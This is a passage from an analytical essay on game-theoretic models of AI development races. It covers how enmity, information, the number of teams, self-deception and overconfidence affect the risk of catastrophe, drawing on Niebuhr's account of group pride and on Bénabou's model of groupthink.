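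Adding teams usually makes things worse. With μ = 1 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 0 to 60 percent with no information, and from 42 to 67 percent with public information. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed. Once there are enough firms, they race even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would also hit firms that stayed out, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

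Adding teams can reduce the risk only when information is private. At an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 1, moving from two teams to five still raises the risk from 56 to 72 percent, but at μ = 5 it lowers the risk from 3.0 to 1.3 percent. Each team is more willing to cut corners in the second case, doing so if its capability is below 3 when there are five teams, compared with 1.5 when there are two. But a disaster is possible only if the winner is below the threshold, which means that every team has to be. That happens 9 percent of the time with two teams and about 8 percent with five. The best of five weak teams also tends to be closer to the threshold than the better of two, and so takes more precautions. Armstrong and colleagues did not think this was much of an argument for splitting teams up, since the new teams would have to forget what they knew about one another.

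The most surprising result is that information can raise the danger. Teams are never worse off when they all know nothing, and in the table they are always better off. Whether private information (each team knows only its own capability) or public information (each team knows everyone's) is more dangerous depends on the other parameters. At μ = 1 and an enmity of 0.5, public information is safer because some teams can see that they are too far apart for racing to be worthwhile. At higher values of μ, private information is safer. With μ = 5 and an enmity of 1, for example, the risk is about 5 percent under private information and 19 percent under public information. Under private information, disaster can happen only when all the teams are weak, while under public information it can happen whenever the two best teams are close in capability, however strong they are.

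This result depends partly on the rule that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) built a version of the model with two states in which luck also matters. They found that no information was still never riskier than private information. Public information was riskier than private information only when a small lead made victory very likely. In one set of calculations with an enmity of 0.9, the order switched where a score advantage of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time. If luck matters more than that, the race is safer when the states know each other's capabilities than when they know only their own.

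Emery-Xu and colleagues give the space race as an example of a close contest made worse by public information. Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States then hurried. Its launch in December failed, but it put a satellite into orbit in January. This fits the prediction that news of a close rival makes a team speed up. It is weaker evidence about safety, since the December launch may have failed only because rockets were hard to build, and Sputnik also hurt American pride, which the model leaves out.

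### What the model assumes away

Each team chooses only once. The ratchet illustrates how teams might reach the equilibrium, but the model solves for the equilibrium directly. No team can see a rival slow down and respond by slowing down too, or threaten to speed up if the rival does. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin* that the model therefore leaves out questions about observing rivals and coordinating over time. In later models that include these questions, self-interest can sometimes stop a race, and openness can help. So the finding about information applies to what teams know about each other's strength, and it is a poor argument against inspectors who check whether a rival has kept a promise.

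The teams in the model also all know the risk. A team that chooses a safety level of 0.7 knows that its AI has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster, and its rivals know the same trade-off applies to them. Real developers disagree widely about the danger, and a model in which some teams misjudged it could give quite different results.

In the model, enmity is the same for every team, and racing does not change it. Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish two reasons why it might be high. States may already be bitter rivals, or the technology may be so powerful that losing would threaten their security. They suggest that the United States would presumably have taken fewer risks in building the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. This could reflect American feelings about Germany, but a Nazi bomb would also have been more dangerous to Americans than a British one.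 Enmity combines both reasons in a single number, as the winner's advantage does in the model of Roussel and colleagues.

Armstrong and colleagues mentioned but did not model enmity above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success. At an enmity of 1, their model treats a disaster and a rival's victory as equally bad. The model must therefore assign a lower enmity to anyone who fears human extinction more than defeat, however much they hate their rival. Roussel and colleagues let the severity of a disaster vary separately and restricted each country to racing or pausing. With these changes, some of their races became trust games.

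Finally, the model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the risk is higher if the losers' experiments are dangerous too. Each state's safety then also depends on how careful its rivals are, so its own precautions protect it less and it has less reason to take them. The original model therefore probably understates the risk of a race.

### Predictions

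The following predictions assume that teams understand their situation and respond only to the payoffs. Several of them conflict with what Niebuhr would expect.

1. Teams will cut safety even if they see the danger clearly, but only as far as the consequences make it worthwhile. If a safer choice pays better, they will take it. Niebuhr expected groups to keep going beyond that point.

2. A group will choose the same safety level as an individual who has the same capability, information and payoffs. On Niebuhr's account, the group should take more risks.

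3. Stronger teams will be more careful. When teams know only their own strength, precautions will increase with capability, and when they know everyone's, the winner's precautions will increase with its lead. Niebuhr thought that the will to dominate grew with power. A company far ahead of its rivals would therefore be a good test: the model predicts that it will use its lead to take more precautions, while Niebuhr would expect it to find reasons to press on.

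4. When capabilities are public, the closest races will be the most dangerous. A leader that learns a rival has almost caught up should reduce its precautions, even if it feels no more hostile than before. Butterfield hoped that rivals would be less dangerous if they understood each other better, but he meant understanding each other's fears, and the model is about knowing each other's strength.

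5. More competitors will usually mean more danger. Niebuhr wanted groups with competing interests to check one another. The two views are compatible if the other groups can inspect or punish a reckless team. If all they can do is overtake it, the model predicts that they will make it more reckless.

6. Sharing the prize will make teams safer without any change in their attitudes. If developers had a reliable agreement to share the benefits and still cut as many corners, the model would be missing something, and pride would be one candidate.

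7. Cheaper precautions will make the race safer. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and private information, halving the cost of safety reduces the chance of disaster from 67 to 33 percent when μ starts at 1. Niebuhr expected groups to treat new safety as permission for new ambitions, which would use up some or all of that gain.

8. Mistakes about the danger will not systematically favour the team that makes them. Strictly speaking, the model's teams make no mistakes, but it contains nothing that would produce the self-serving errors Niebuhr expected.

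## Models in which self-interest can also stop a race

Unlike the precipice model, some newer models let rivals observe and respond to each other, or allow a disaster to be much worse than losing the race. In several of these, purely self-interested players will stop racing under some conditions. Selfish incentives alone cannot explain a race that continues under those conditions.

### A safety threshold that both firms can see

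In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that choose how fast to advance their technology, from a complete pause to full speed, and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold marks the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a fixed rate, more slowly than a racing firm advances. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster could happen at any moment, and the risk may increase as the firm gets further above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

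Suppose, purely for illustration, that safety improves at half the speed of a racing firm, that racing raises a firm's profits by 8 percent a year, and that a racing rival lowers them by 4 percent. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow by 4 percent a year. If both pace, moving along the threshold at half speed, profits grow by 2 percent. Slowing down together lowers each firm's growth by 2 points. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses 4 points, because it gives up half of its own 8 percent and its rival's racing still lowers its profits by the full 4 percent.

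If the risk above the threshold is constant and below 2 percent a year, the extra growth is worth more than the safety, even when both firms could slow down together. Permanent pacing is then not an equilibrium, and both firms race.

If the risk is between 2 and 4 percent, racing and pacing are both equilibria. If the risk is 3 percent and firms discount future profits at 10 percent a year, pacing together is worth 12.5 years of current profits to each firm, and racing together is worth 11.1. A pacing firm has no reason to speed up, because its rival would match it and both would end up in the less valuable race. But if both are already racing, a firm that slows down alone falls behind without reducing the danger, which depends on the more advanced firm.

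Above 4 percent, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing in all circumstances is not. A firm in the lead would do better to spend some time at the threshold, even against a rival that never slowed down, because the safety would be worth more to it than the part of its lead that it lost. A firm can therefore no longer credibly threaten to race whatever happens.

The payoffs from racing and pacing can be very close. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm has a small lead over a rival that always races. If the firm paces until the rival catches up and then races, its payoff is only about 1.5 percent lower than if it races from the start. The model still predicts that the firm will race, but in a real company, a small concern about reputation or staff could outweigh that difference.

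How far the firms' technology is already ahead of safety also matters, because technology above the threshold remains dangerous during a pause. In the example with a 3 percent risk, two evenly matched firms would wait for safety to catch up if this took less than about 2.6 years. If it took longer, they would race, since waiting would mean years of lost growth as well as continued danger. Firms that put off slowing down can therefore reach a point where slowing down is no longer in their interest.

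Two kinds of safety progress have opposite effects here. If safety research sped up from half to three-quarters of racing speed, the cut-offs would fall from 2 and 4 percent to 1 and 2 percent. Racing would then no longer be an equilibrium at a 3 percent risk, because the firms would give up so little growth by keeping to the threshold. If instead a discovery cut the risk of going beyond the threshold from 3 percent to 1 percent, racing would be the only equilibrium.

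The model makes pacing look easier than it probably is. In the model, both firms know exactly where the threshold is, and neither can affect how fast it rises. Real developers disagree about how much capability is safe, and they fund much of the safety research themselves. A developer that wants to move faster also has a motive to believe that the threshold is higher, so it may deceive itself about how much capability is safe.

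### Hidden progress and slow news

AI companies often use their most capable systems internally before releasing them. To represent this, Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between developing a system and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the system. A firm that breaks a pacing arrangement can then race for the whole delay before its rival responds. By then, the rival will never catch up, because it can go no faster than the firm that broke the arrangement.

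In the example with a 3 percent risk, pacing can survive a delay of up to about eight years. Above 4 percent, it can survive any delay. At 2.2 percent, it can survive only about 16 months, because the firms gain so little from pacing that even a small secret lead is worth having. Secrecy is therefore most damaging when pacing is only slightly better than racing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as staff from the nonprofit METR, could shorten the delay by reporting on unreleased systems. In their model, those systems are harmless until deployment, which may be too optimistic, since a company could lose control of an AI it was still testing.

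More openness does not always help, however. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can never restart once they stop. Each firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped, and neither is sure whether the other is rational or would race no matter what. The firms could stop together on an agreed date, or one could stop first and hope that the other follows.

Faster news makes it less risky to stop first, because a rational rival finds out sooner and stops too. But faster news also makes it more tempting to break an agreement to stop together. A firm then loses less by carrying on past the agreed date until it has seen its rival stop, but if both firms do this, neither stops.

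In one example, each firm thinks there is about one chance in twelve that its rival is rational. If the unit of time is a year, disaster comes after about a year of racing on average. If news takes more than about 28 months on average to arrive, the firms can still stop together on an agreed date, although racing until disaster is also an equilibrium. If it takes between about 7 and 28 months, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. If it takes less than about 7 months, it is worth stopping first. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make an agreement impossible, while a much larger one would make it unnecessary. This result probably depends on the rule that firms cannot restart, which makes it very risky to stop on trust. Real companies can usually resume work if a rival turns out to be cheating.

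### When losing control is worse than losing the race

Roussel and colleagues model two states, one of which may be ahead of the other. Each can race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, a figure based on surveys of researchers. A state that pauses takes every precaution, which slows it down, but it can still win safely later. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and, in the most hostile case, 0 to its rival. Losing control lowers both states' payoffs by C, which can be larger than 1, so the harm from a catastrophe can be much greater than the difference between winning and losing.

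Their formulas give the value of C at which a state should pause. Suppose the two states are equally capable, are bitter rivals, and know fairly well what it takes to build the technology (in the model's terms, the uncertainty is 0.1). If both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of a safe win, so each expects 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to about 82 percent. Its expected payoff is then

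0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C).

This equals 0.5 when C is about 1.6. If losing control is worse than that, a state that expects its rival to pause should pause too.

If the rival races, the case for pausing is much weaker. A state that pauses alone has only an 18 percent chance of winning, and its reckless rival will probably win instead, so pausing cuts the chance of catastrophe only from 15 percent to about 12. The state should then pause only if C is above about 8.9. When C is between 1.6 and 8.9, the two states are in a trust game.

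The results change if one state has a clear lead. The table compares equal states with a case in which the leader would have an 88 percent chance of winning if both paused.

| Position | Pauses if the rival pauses, when C is above | Pauses even if the rival races, when C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Clear leader | any cost | 1.4 |
| Clear laggard | 3.6 | 16.4 |

There are four possible outcomes. Both states race if C is low, and both pause if it is high enough. Equal states may also face a trust problem. If one state has a clear lead and C is 2, for example, only the laggard races. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway and does not want to risk a catastrophe. The laggard accepts that risk because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent.

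If C is 5 and one state has this clear lead, the only equilibrium is for both states to pause. If the laggard then catches up, the two states enter a trust game and may end up racing, even though a catastrophe would be just as bad as before. Close races are also dangerous in the precipice model when capabilities are public, but in that model no agreement between the players was possible.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between states that learn about a technology over time and can wait until they understand it better before using it. A laggard with a moderate dislike of the leader, or with little chance of winning, does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. A capable laggard that hates the leader will use it even while behind, so the shared risk can fall when that laggard catches up. Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology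 safer can increase the total risk, because states may respond by deploying more dangerous versions of it. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, which also covers races between states, races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory nearly certain. Similarly, Roussel and colleagues find that doubling the uncertainty about what it takes to build the technology lowers the value of C above which equal states should pause, even against a racing rival, from 8.9 to about 2.2.

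Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried about losing control, citing open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several countries have founded since 2023. This is reasonable evidence that the public and some officials are assigning a higher value to C. But the model's prediction depends on how many times worse than defeat a government thinks a catastrophe would be, which polls do not measure. A government would race against an equal rival that had paused if it put the figure at 1.4, but not if it put it at 1.8.

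### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a worse catastrophe does not discourage a race. In Tan's model, two players compete to deploy a powerful AI. The first to deploy pays the deployment cost and wins the prize if the AI works. If the AI fails, both players suffer the same catastrophe, so the one that waited is no safer.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, the AI has an 80 percent chance of working, and each player would lose 900 in a catastrophe. The first to deploy can expect 80 − 180 − 10 = −110. The other gets no share of the prize and can expect −180. Deploying has a negative expected payoff, but it is still better by 70 than letting the rival deploy. If each player would lose 1,800 instead, the payoffs would be −290 and −360. The difference would still be 70, because the expected loss from a catastrophe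 is the same whichever player deploys and so cancels out.

Tan's "suicide region" is the set of cases in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. In this example, it includes every prize worth between 12.5 and 237.5. If the loss from the catastrophe were 1,800, the region would extend to 462.5, because a worse catastrophe makes deployment unwise in more cases but doesn't make players less eager to go first.

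The calculation is correct, but it only compares deploying first with letting the rival deploy first. If neither deployed, both would get 0, which is much better than −110. Tan omits this possibility because the model describes a race that is already under way, in which the rival's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". On that assumption, waiting cannot make a catastrophe less likely.

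The same cancellation occurs in the game between developers A and B. If B races and the chance of disaster is 20 percent, A's payoff is 80 higher if it races too, however bad the disaster would be. But if B holds back, the size of the disaster matters a great deal and can give A reason to hold back as well. The models of Tan and of Roussel and colleagues can therefore assume an equally bad catastrophe and still lead to opposite recommendations, because they differ over whether one side's restraint can make the catastrophe less likely, either by influencing the rival or by leaving a careful developer some chance of winning.

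Tan's assumption seems most plausible in the last days of a race, when a rival may be about to deploy and there is no time to negotiate. It is less plausible over several years of development, when each side can see some of what the other does and respond. Tan partly agrees, writing that the leader would go back to weighing the risk of catastrophe if reliable monitoring showed that a rival could not deploy for a long time. But near the end of the race, Tan expects the same monitoring to alarm a laggard into deploying an unsafe system first.

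A player's confidence in its own safety can make the race even worse. Suppose a developer thinks its AI has an 85 percent chance of working and its rival's has a 75 percent chance. It believes that deploying first would cut the chance of catastrophe by 10 points, which is worth 90 if a catastrophe means a loss of 900. Deployment costs 10, so the developer would go ahead even if the AI were worth nothing to it. Tan calls this extra motive the saviour premium. It grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the developers most afraid of AI could be in the greatest hurry to build it. If two rivals each believe they are the safer one, at least one of them is wrong. Tan takes these beliefs as given, so the model would give the same result whether they were honest mistakes or self-deception.

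### When incentives allow more than one outcome

In the example of the two firms facing a 3 percent risk, both could pace indefinitely or both could race until disaster, with the same profits, patience and information. The outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do, and those expectations could come from past dealings, a public agreement or a rumour about a new data centre.

Pride and fear could also affect the expectations, but a race under these conditions is not by itself evidence of either. The firms might have started racing when the risk was only 1 percent and racing was the only equilibrium. If the risk later rose to 3 percent, each could go on racing only because the other did. In the Fudenberg and Koh model, both could then do better by pacing, provided they were not already too far beyond the safety threshold. The 2026 calls from AI companies for everyone to slow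 down together would make sense in such a situation.

Expectations can also be self-fulfilling. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a prisoner's dilemma, then lower the payoff for racing together from 2 to 1 because of the risks, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner may not gain lasting dominance. A rival could, for instance, steal the winner's system or sabotage its data centres. A country that expects its rival to hold back now gets 3 whether it races or holds back. If it expects the rival to race, it still does better to race, getting 1 rather than 0.

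Racing is never the worse choice in this version of their table, so the table alone does not show that a country should hold back. Their stronger argument is that a country's choice affects its rival's. By racing, a country may convince its rival that restraint is hopeless and so bring about the race it feared. The table leaves out this effect because it assumes each side takes the other's move as fixed.

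The incentive account and Niebuhr's are therefore better tested in situations with only one equilibrium. Where there are several, the incentive account is consistent with both racing and restraint, so neither outcome counts against it. But if the danger is so great that a firm would gain by slowing down even while its rival races, and the firm understands this but keeps going at full speed, collective egoism could explain its behavior and incentives could not. A trust game can also provide a test, but only once inspectors have shown each side that the other has stopped.

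The models also suggest that self-serving errors would matter most when they move leaders' estimate of the risk across one of the cut-offs. Leaders who believed the risk was 1 percent when the evidence supported 3 percent would rule out pacing for no good reason. If they believed it was 0.3 percent when the evidence supported 1 percent, they would be about as wrong in proportion, but they would have raced even with an accurate estimate. To find out whether self-deception caused a race, a researcher would need to know what the leaders believed about the danger, what the evidence supported, and whether the difference was enough to change their best choice.

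## Putting pride and self-deception into the models

A model of a race starts from numbers for what each side wants and believes, and is used to predict what each side will do. It seldom explains where the numbers come from. Roussel and colleagues, for example, treat the harm from losing control of an AI as a fixed quantity, and leave each country's own belief about that harm to future work. Niebuhr's account could explain these numbers, and so complement the models rather than compete with them. The precipice model is convenient for trying this because it already has a number for how much a team minds losing, and it is easy to add one for how badly a team misjudges the danger. The calculations below extend the model and are not results from Armstrong and colleagues.

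### Pride as enmity

A team's enmity can combine real losses, such as customers or military security that would go to the winner, with resentment at coming second.

Suppose two teams don't know how strong either of them is, and μ, the weight of skill, is 1. Each team's safety level is then μ/(en), or 1/(2e). If the real losses justify an enmity of 0.5, both teams take complete precautions. If resentment doubles their enmity to 1, the chance of disaster rises from 0 to 50 percent. If it doubles again to 2, the chance rises to 75 percent. With an enmity of 2, each team would rather have a disaster than see its rival succeed, but neither can do better by changing only its own safety level.

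Each further doubling adds less, and going from 0.25 to 0.5 adds nothing, because the teams take complete precautions at both levels. Pride therefore does the most harm between rivals that have some real reason to compete, but not enough to make them reckless without pride.

Resentment can push enmity above 1, but the pleasure of winning can't. Suppose a team with an enmity of 0.5 comes to value its own success twice as much. A rival's success is then worth a quarter as much to the team as its own, instead of half, so its enmity rises to 0.75. However much the team enjoys winning, it still prefers a rival's success to a disaster, so its enmity stays below 1. If everyone's capability is public, raising enmity above 1 through resentment makes no further difference, because at 1 the runner-up is already willing to give up all its precautions to overtake.

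An observer who sees only how much the teams skimp on safety cannot tell resentment from real losses. An agreement to share the prize could help tell them apart. If the teams' enmity of 1 consists entirely of real losses, an agreement that halves those losses lowers the risk from 50 percent to 0. If half of the enmity is resentment, which the agreement does not reduce, enmity falls only to 0.75 and the risk to 33 percent.

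### Underrating the danger

Now suppose the teams deceive themselves about the risk. With a safety level of s, the true chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 − s, but every team believes it is k(1 − s), with k below 1. If k is 0.8, a team that faces a 50 percent chance of disaster thinks the chance is 40 percent.

As before, a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. It believes that a winning AI works with probability 1 − k(1 − s), so it values winning over losing at e times that figure. The cut also makes its own AI more dangerous in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, but it thinks the increase is only kε. The teams stop cutting when the gain and the cost look equal to them:

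e[1 − k(1 − s)]/μ = k/n, which gives s = μ/(en) − (1 − k)/k.

The teams take no precautions if the result is below 0 and complete precautions if it is above 1. The first term is the safety level that accurate teams would choose. The second is how much the mistake lowers that level, and it is the same at every level of enmity as long as safety stays between 0 and 1.

| Enmity | Belief about danger | Safety level | True risk | Risk the teams believe in |
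|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | accurate | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | k = 0.8 | 0.75 | 25% | 20% |
| 1 | accurate | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | k = 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% | 60% |
| 2 | accurate | 0.25 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | k = 0.8 | 0 | 100% | 80% |

At an enmity of 1, self-deceived teams believe that disaster is 60 percent likely, while accurate teams would put the chance at 50 percent. The self-deceived teams underestimate how much danger each cut in safety adds, so they make more cuts, until even their own estimate of the risk is higher than the accurate teams' would be. Developers who speak openly of a high risk may therefore still be underestimating it.

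Exaggerated fear has the opposite effect. If all the teams overrate the danger by a quarter (k = 1.25), the true risk at an enmity of 1 falls to 30 percent, and each team's true expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.35.

The risk is higher if each team applies the 20 percent discount to its own AI but judges its rival's correctly. With enmity at 0.5, the risk is 33 percent instead of 25, because each team also thinks that winning would keep a more dangerous AI from being built. The saviour premium in Tan's model is the same effect in a different kind of race.

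### Pride in strength

Vanity and fear can also make a group misjudge its own strength, sometimes with opposite effects. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity. Suppose enmity is 1 and the true lead is 0.3. A leader that judges its lead correctly runs a 70 percent risk. A frightened leader that puts its lead at 0.1 takes fewer precautions, which raises the risk to 90 percent. American officials made this kind of mistake in the late 1950s, when they feared a "missile gap" although their country was ahead. A vain leader that puts its lead at 0.5 takes more precautions, which lowers the risk to 50 percent.

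The vain leader is still dangerous. A runner-up that knows the true lead can cut its safety to just under 0.2 and overtake, which brings the risk to 80 percent. If the runner-up also believes the lead is 0.5, it sees no way to win, and the risk is only 50 percent. A leader that believes its lead is above 0.6 would reduce the risk even against a runner-up that knows the true lead, because the runner-up could then win with a safety level above 0.3.

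In this model, the effect of pride depends on what the group is proud of. A company that overrates its engineers takes more care, and one that overrates its safety work takes less. Niebuhr expected both kinds of pride but did not say which would be stronger.

### How a race selects the overconfident

So far every team has made the same mistake. Suppose instead that one team underrates the danger (k = 0.8), its rival sees it accurately, and each correctly expects what the other will do. With an enmity of 1, μ = 1 and no information about capability, the first team chooses a safety level of about 0.38 and the second about 0.46. The first wins about 58 percent of the time. The risk of disaster rises from 50 percent to about 59 percent, and the team that underrated the danger causes about three-fifths of the disasters. Among many teams with different beliefs, the winner would tend to be one of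 those least worried about the danger.

This requires only variation among the participants in a race, which honest disagreement provides. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that even people who are trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe.

The sorting can begin before anyone starts to compete. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, showed that rational people who start with different beliefs tend to be overoptimistic about whatever they choose to do, because they are more likely to choose options whose chances of success they have overestimated. Suppose the true chance of an AI disaster is 20 percent, and possible founders' estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 40 percent, so that their average is correct. If founders enter the race only when their own estimate is below 10 percent, a quarter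 of them enter, and their average estimate is 5 percent. Van den Steen found that the same process leads people to credit their successes to their own choices, blame their failures on circumstances, and expect too often that they will outperform others. Niebuhr would have recognised all of this as pride, but here it arises without any motive for self-deception.

Selection could also favour people who overrate their own strength. Johnson and Fowler (2009), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, modelled two individuals who can each claim a prize. If only one claims it, that one gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, both suffer a loss from fighting, and the stronger one wins the prize. Neither can judge the other's strength exactly. Those who overrate themselves claim prizes that stronger but more cautious rivals leave alone, and they don't avoid fights they would have won. In the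 more realistic version of the model, the population becomes overconfident if the prize is worth more than about 0.7 times the loss from a fight, and underconfident if it is worth less. Unbiased judgement lasts only if the ratio is exactly at the threshold. The bias in either direction grows with uncertainty about rivals, so Johnson and Fowler expected overconfidence to be especially common with new and complex technologies, provided the prize is large enough.

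The precipice model gives the opposite result for the same trait. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and each knows only its own capability. A team with a capability of 0.4 should choose a safety level of 0.2, and it will win 40 percent of the time. If it thinks its capability is 0.6, it chooses 0.3 and wins only 20 percent of the time. The results differ because Johnson and Fowler's individuals decide whether to compete, while these teams are already competing. Confidence in its strength can lead a group to enter a race, and a low estimate of the danger then helps it win. *Delusions of Grandeur and Their Benefits (and Hazards)* (2026) models contests in which deluded optimism keeps people searching after disappointing results, though the gains from this persistence go disproportionately to those who end up near the top.

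Johnson and Fowler thought that imitation and learning could spread overconfidence among firms and states much faster than genes could. Failure would normally limit the spread, since reckless firms go bankrupt and others learn from them. Rare catastrophes do little to limit it. A firm that runs a 5 percent risk of disaster every year has a 60 percent chance of getting through ten years without one, and during that time it will look like a success worth copying.

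Overconfidence among the leaders of a race is therefore weak evidence for Niebuhr's view, because the race would select for overconfident leaders even if most people judged the danger accurately. Better evidence would come from people who had not yet gone through that selection.

### When denial spreads

Selection does not explain one of Niebuhr's claims, that people deceive themselves more readily in groups. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) offers a mechanism. In its model, members of a group work on a joint project and all receive the same news about whether it is sound. Each can accept bad news or push it out of mind. They then decide whether to carry on, and learn the outcome only later. While they wait, they feel hope or dread. Denial makes the wait more pleasant but can lead to a serious mistake.

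An example with invented numbers shows how one member's choice depends on the others'. If everyone carries on, each member gains 10 from a sound project and loses 10 from a flawed one. A fifth of that gain or loss depends on what the member does and four-fifths on what the others do. A member who carries on also loses 1 in effort. Expecting a payoff, good or bad, feels a quarter as strong as receiving it. The project has a 90 percent chance of being sound before bad news arrives.

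If the others accept it and stop, a member who does the same ends up with 0. A member who denies it gets 2.5 from the hope of gaining 10, but loses 1 to effort and 2 by carrying on alone. The total is −0.5, so facing the truth is better.

Now suppose the others deny the news and carry on. This member will lose 8 because of them, whatever he does. If he accepts the truth, he also suffers 2 in dread, for a total of −10. If he joins in the denial, he loses the full 10, plus 1 in effort. But while he waits, he believes that the project is probably sound, with an expected payoff of 8, and that hope is worth 2 to him. His total is −9, so denial is better.

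Both outcomes are equilibria, although everyone prefers the one in which all of them face the truth. This is a trust game in which the players choose what to believe. Denial spreads when other people's denial makes the truth worse to face, a principle Bénabou calls "Mutually Assured Delusion". When other people's optimism helps, as it can in a sports team, it makes bad news easier to accept, so denial by some makes others less likely to deny the truth.

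A person working alone on the same project would bear the whole loss of 10 from carrying on, and so would face the facts. Bénabou shows more generally that sometimes an isolated person never self-deceives but every member of a group does. This is close to Niebuhr's claim that decent people make up self-deceiving groups, and it doesn't require them to be any prouder together than apart. Niebuhr's argument suggests that people take comfort from hearing others repeat a flattering story, whereas in Bénabou's model members learn nothing from one another, and denial spreads only because they share the consequences of one another's actions.

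Several of Bénabou's other results bear on a technology race. Denial spreads from leaders to subordinates when leaders' mistakes harm subordinates more than subordinates' mistakes harm leaders. It is most likely where a new technology is usually profitable but has a small chance of disaster, and where people have few ways out. If people's fates are tied closely enough, worse news can push a realistic group into denial. The same logic could extend across rival companies. An engineer who thinks every other developer will continue regardless gains little except dread from accepting that the work is dangerous. This holds only if the engineer also thinks that stopping would do little good, and the model would predict realism for anyone who could make a real difference.

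Bénabou's evidence that such denial is sincere comes mostly from finance. Middle managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the American housing bubble than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries. They would hardly have risked their own money if they had known that the market was about to fall. It is harder to tell whether they picked up their confidence in the market from colleagues or took the job because they already had it.

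Laboratory evidence on contagion is mixed. Oprea and Yuksel (2021), in *Social Exchange of Motivated Beliefs*, asked people how likely they were to have scored in the top half on an intelligence test, then let them watch the estimate of someone with a similar score. People raised their estimates when the other person was more optimistic, but did not lower them when the other was more pessimistic, so the group became more overconfident. That resembles the mutual flattery in Niebuhr's account more than Bénabou's mechanism, since one person's inflated self-opinion did not harm the other. In an online experiment, Grunewald et al. found that talking to like-minded people reduced such biases, but made them worse if participants had already seen a range of outside opinions.

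### Whether the numbers can be tested

Anyone who adds enmity and mistaken beliefs to a model can make it fit almost any race. Two teams would produce a true risk of 75 percent with an enmity of 2 and accurate beliefs, with an enmity of 1 and k = 0.8, or with an enmity of 0.5 and k of about 0.57. If a modeller chooses the numbers after seeing the result, the model explains nothing. Bénabou makes much the same complaint about theories that assume a taste for agreeing with the majority. He thinks they have no real predictive content because they give no way to tell where conformity will be strongest.

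Researchers can answer this objection by measuring the numbers separately and then predicting something new. In the example, reliable evidence about the danger would leave the first pair of teams at 75 percent, bring the second down to 50 percent and make the third completely safe. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) already separates some of these causes by distinguishing the players' own taste for risk from their position in the race.

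*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) measured self-deception in five experiments with 1,714 people. Participants had to say which of two patterns had appeared on a screen, knowing that one of them might bring an electric shock or a loss of money. Their answers could not affect the shock or the loss, so accurate answers served them best. They were still worse at recognising the threatening pattern than the other one. The size of this bias differed between people but was stable for each person, as a useful measure needs to be.

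The same experiments give less support to the models' specific predictions. In theory, people should deceive themselves more when the truth is more frightening and less when mistakes have worse consequences. Larger possible losses made participants more anxious but had no significant effect on their wishful thinking. Higher rewards for accuracy reduced wishful thinking only in a task where extra effort could make the pattern clearer. Bénabou had cited an experiment in which people's predictions of a price were biased toward their financial interest, but Engelmann and colleagues report that a later attempt to replicate it found pessimism instead. Caballero and López-Pérez, in *Modelos económicos del optimismo*, similarly find abundant evidence in the wider literature that preferences shape beliefs, but mixed support at best for the economic models' more specific predictions. A measured k may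 therefore be useful for prediction even if nobody can yet say what makes it rise or fall.

Measuring k for an AI developer would be harder than in a laboratory. Engelmann and colleagues knew which pattern they had shown their participants, but nobody knows the true chance of an AI disaster. They also found more wishful thinking when the patterns were more ambiguous. Oprea and Yuksel showed their participants a test result that everyone knew to be 75 percent accurate. On average, it corrected much of the bias participants had picked up from one another, though not necessarily their initial overconfidence. No comparably reliable test exists for the danger of a future AI. Researchers could detect self-deception without knowing the true risk by checking whether a group's estimate moves with its interests, but this would not show how far the estimate was from the truth.

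## Whether groups compete more than individuals in the same game

Niebuhr compared how people treat friends and neighbours with how nations treat their rivals, so his comparison varied both the relationship and the kind of player. Psychologists led by Chester Insko and John Schopler later made a fairer comparison in the laboratory by having individuals play individuals and groups play groups in the same game, with the same payoffs for each person. The groups usually competed more, which psychologists call the discontinuity effect.

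### The standard experiment

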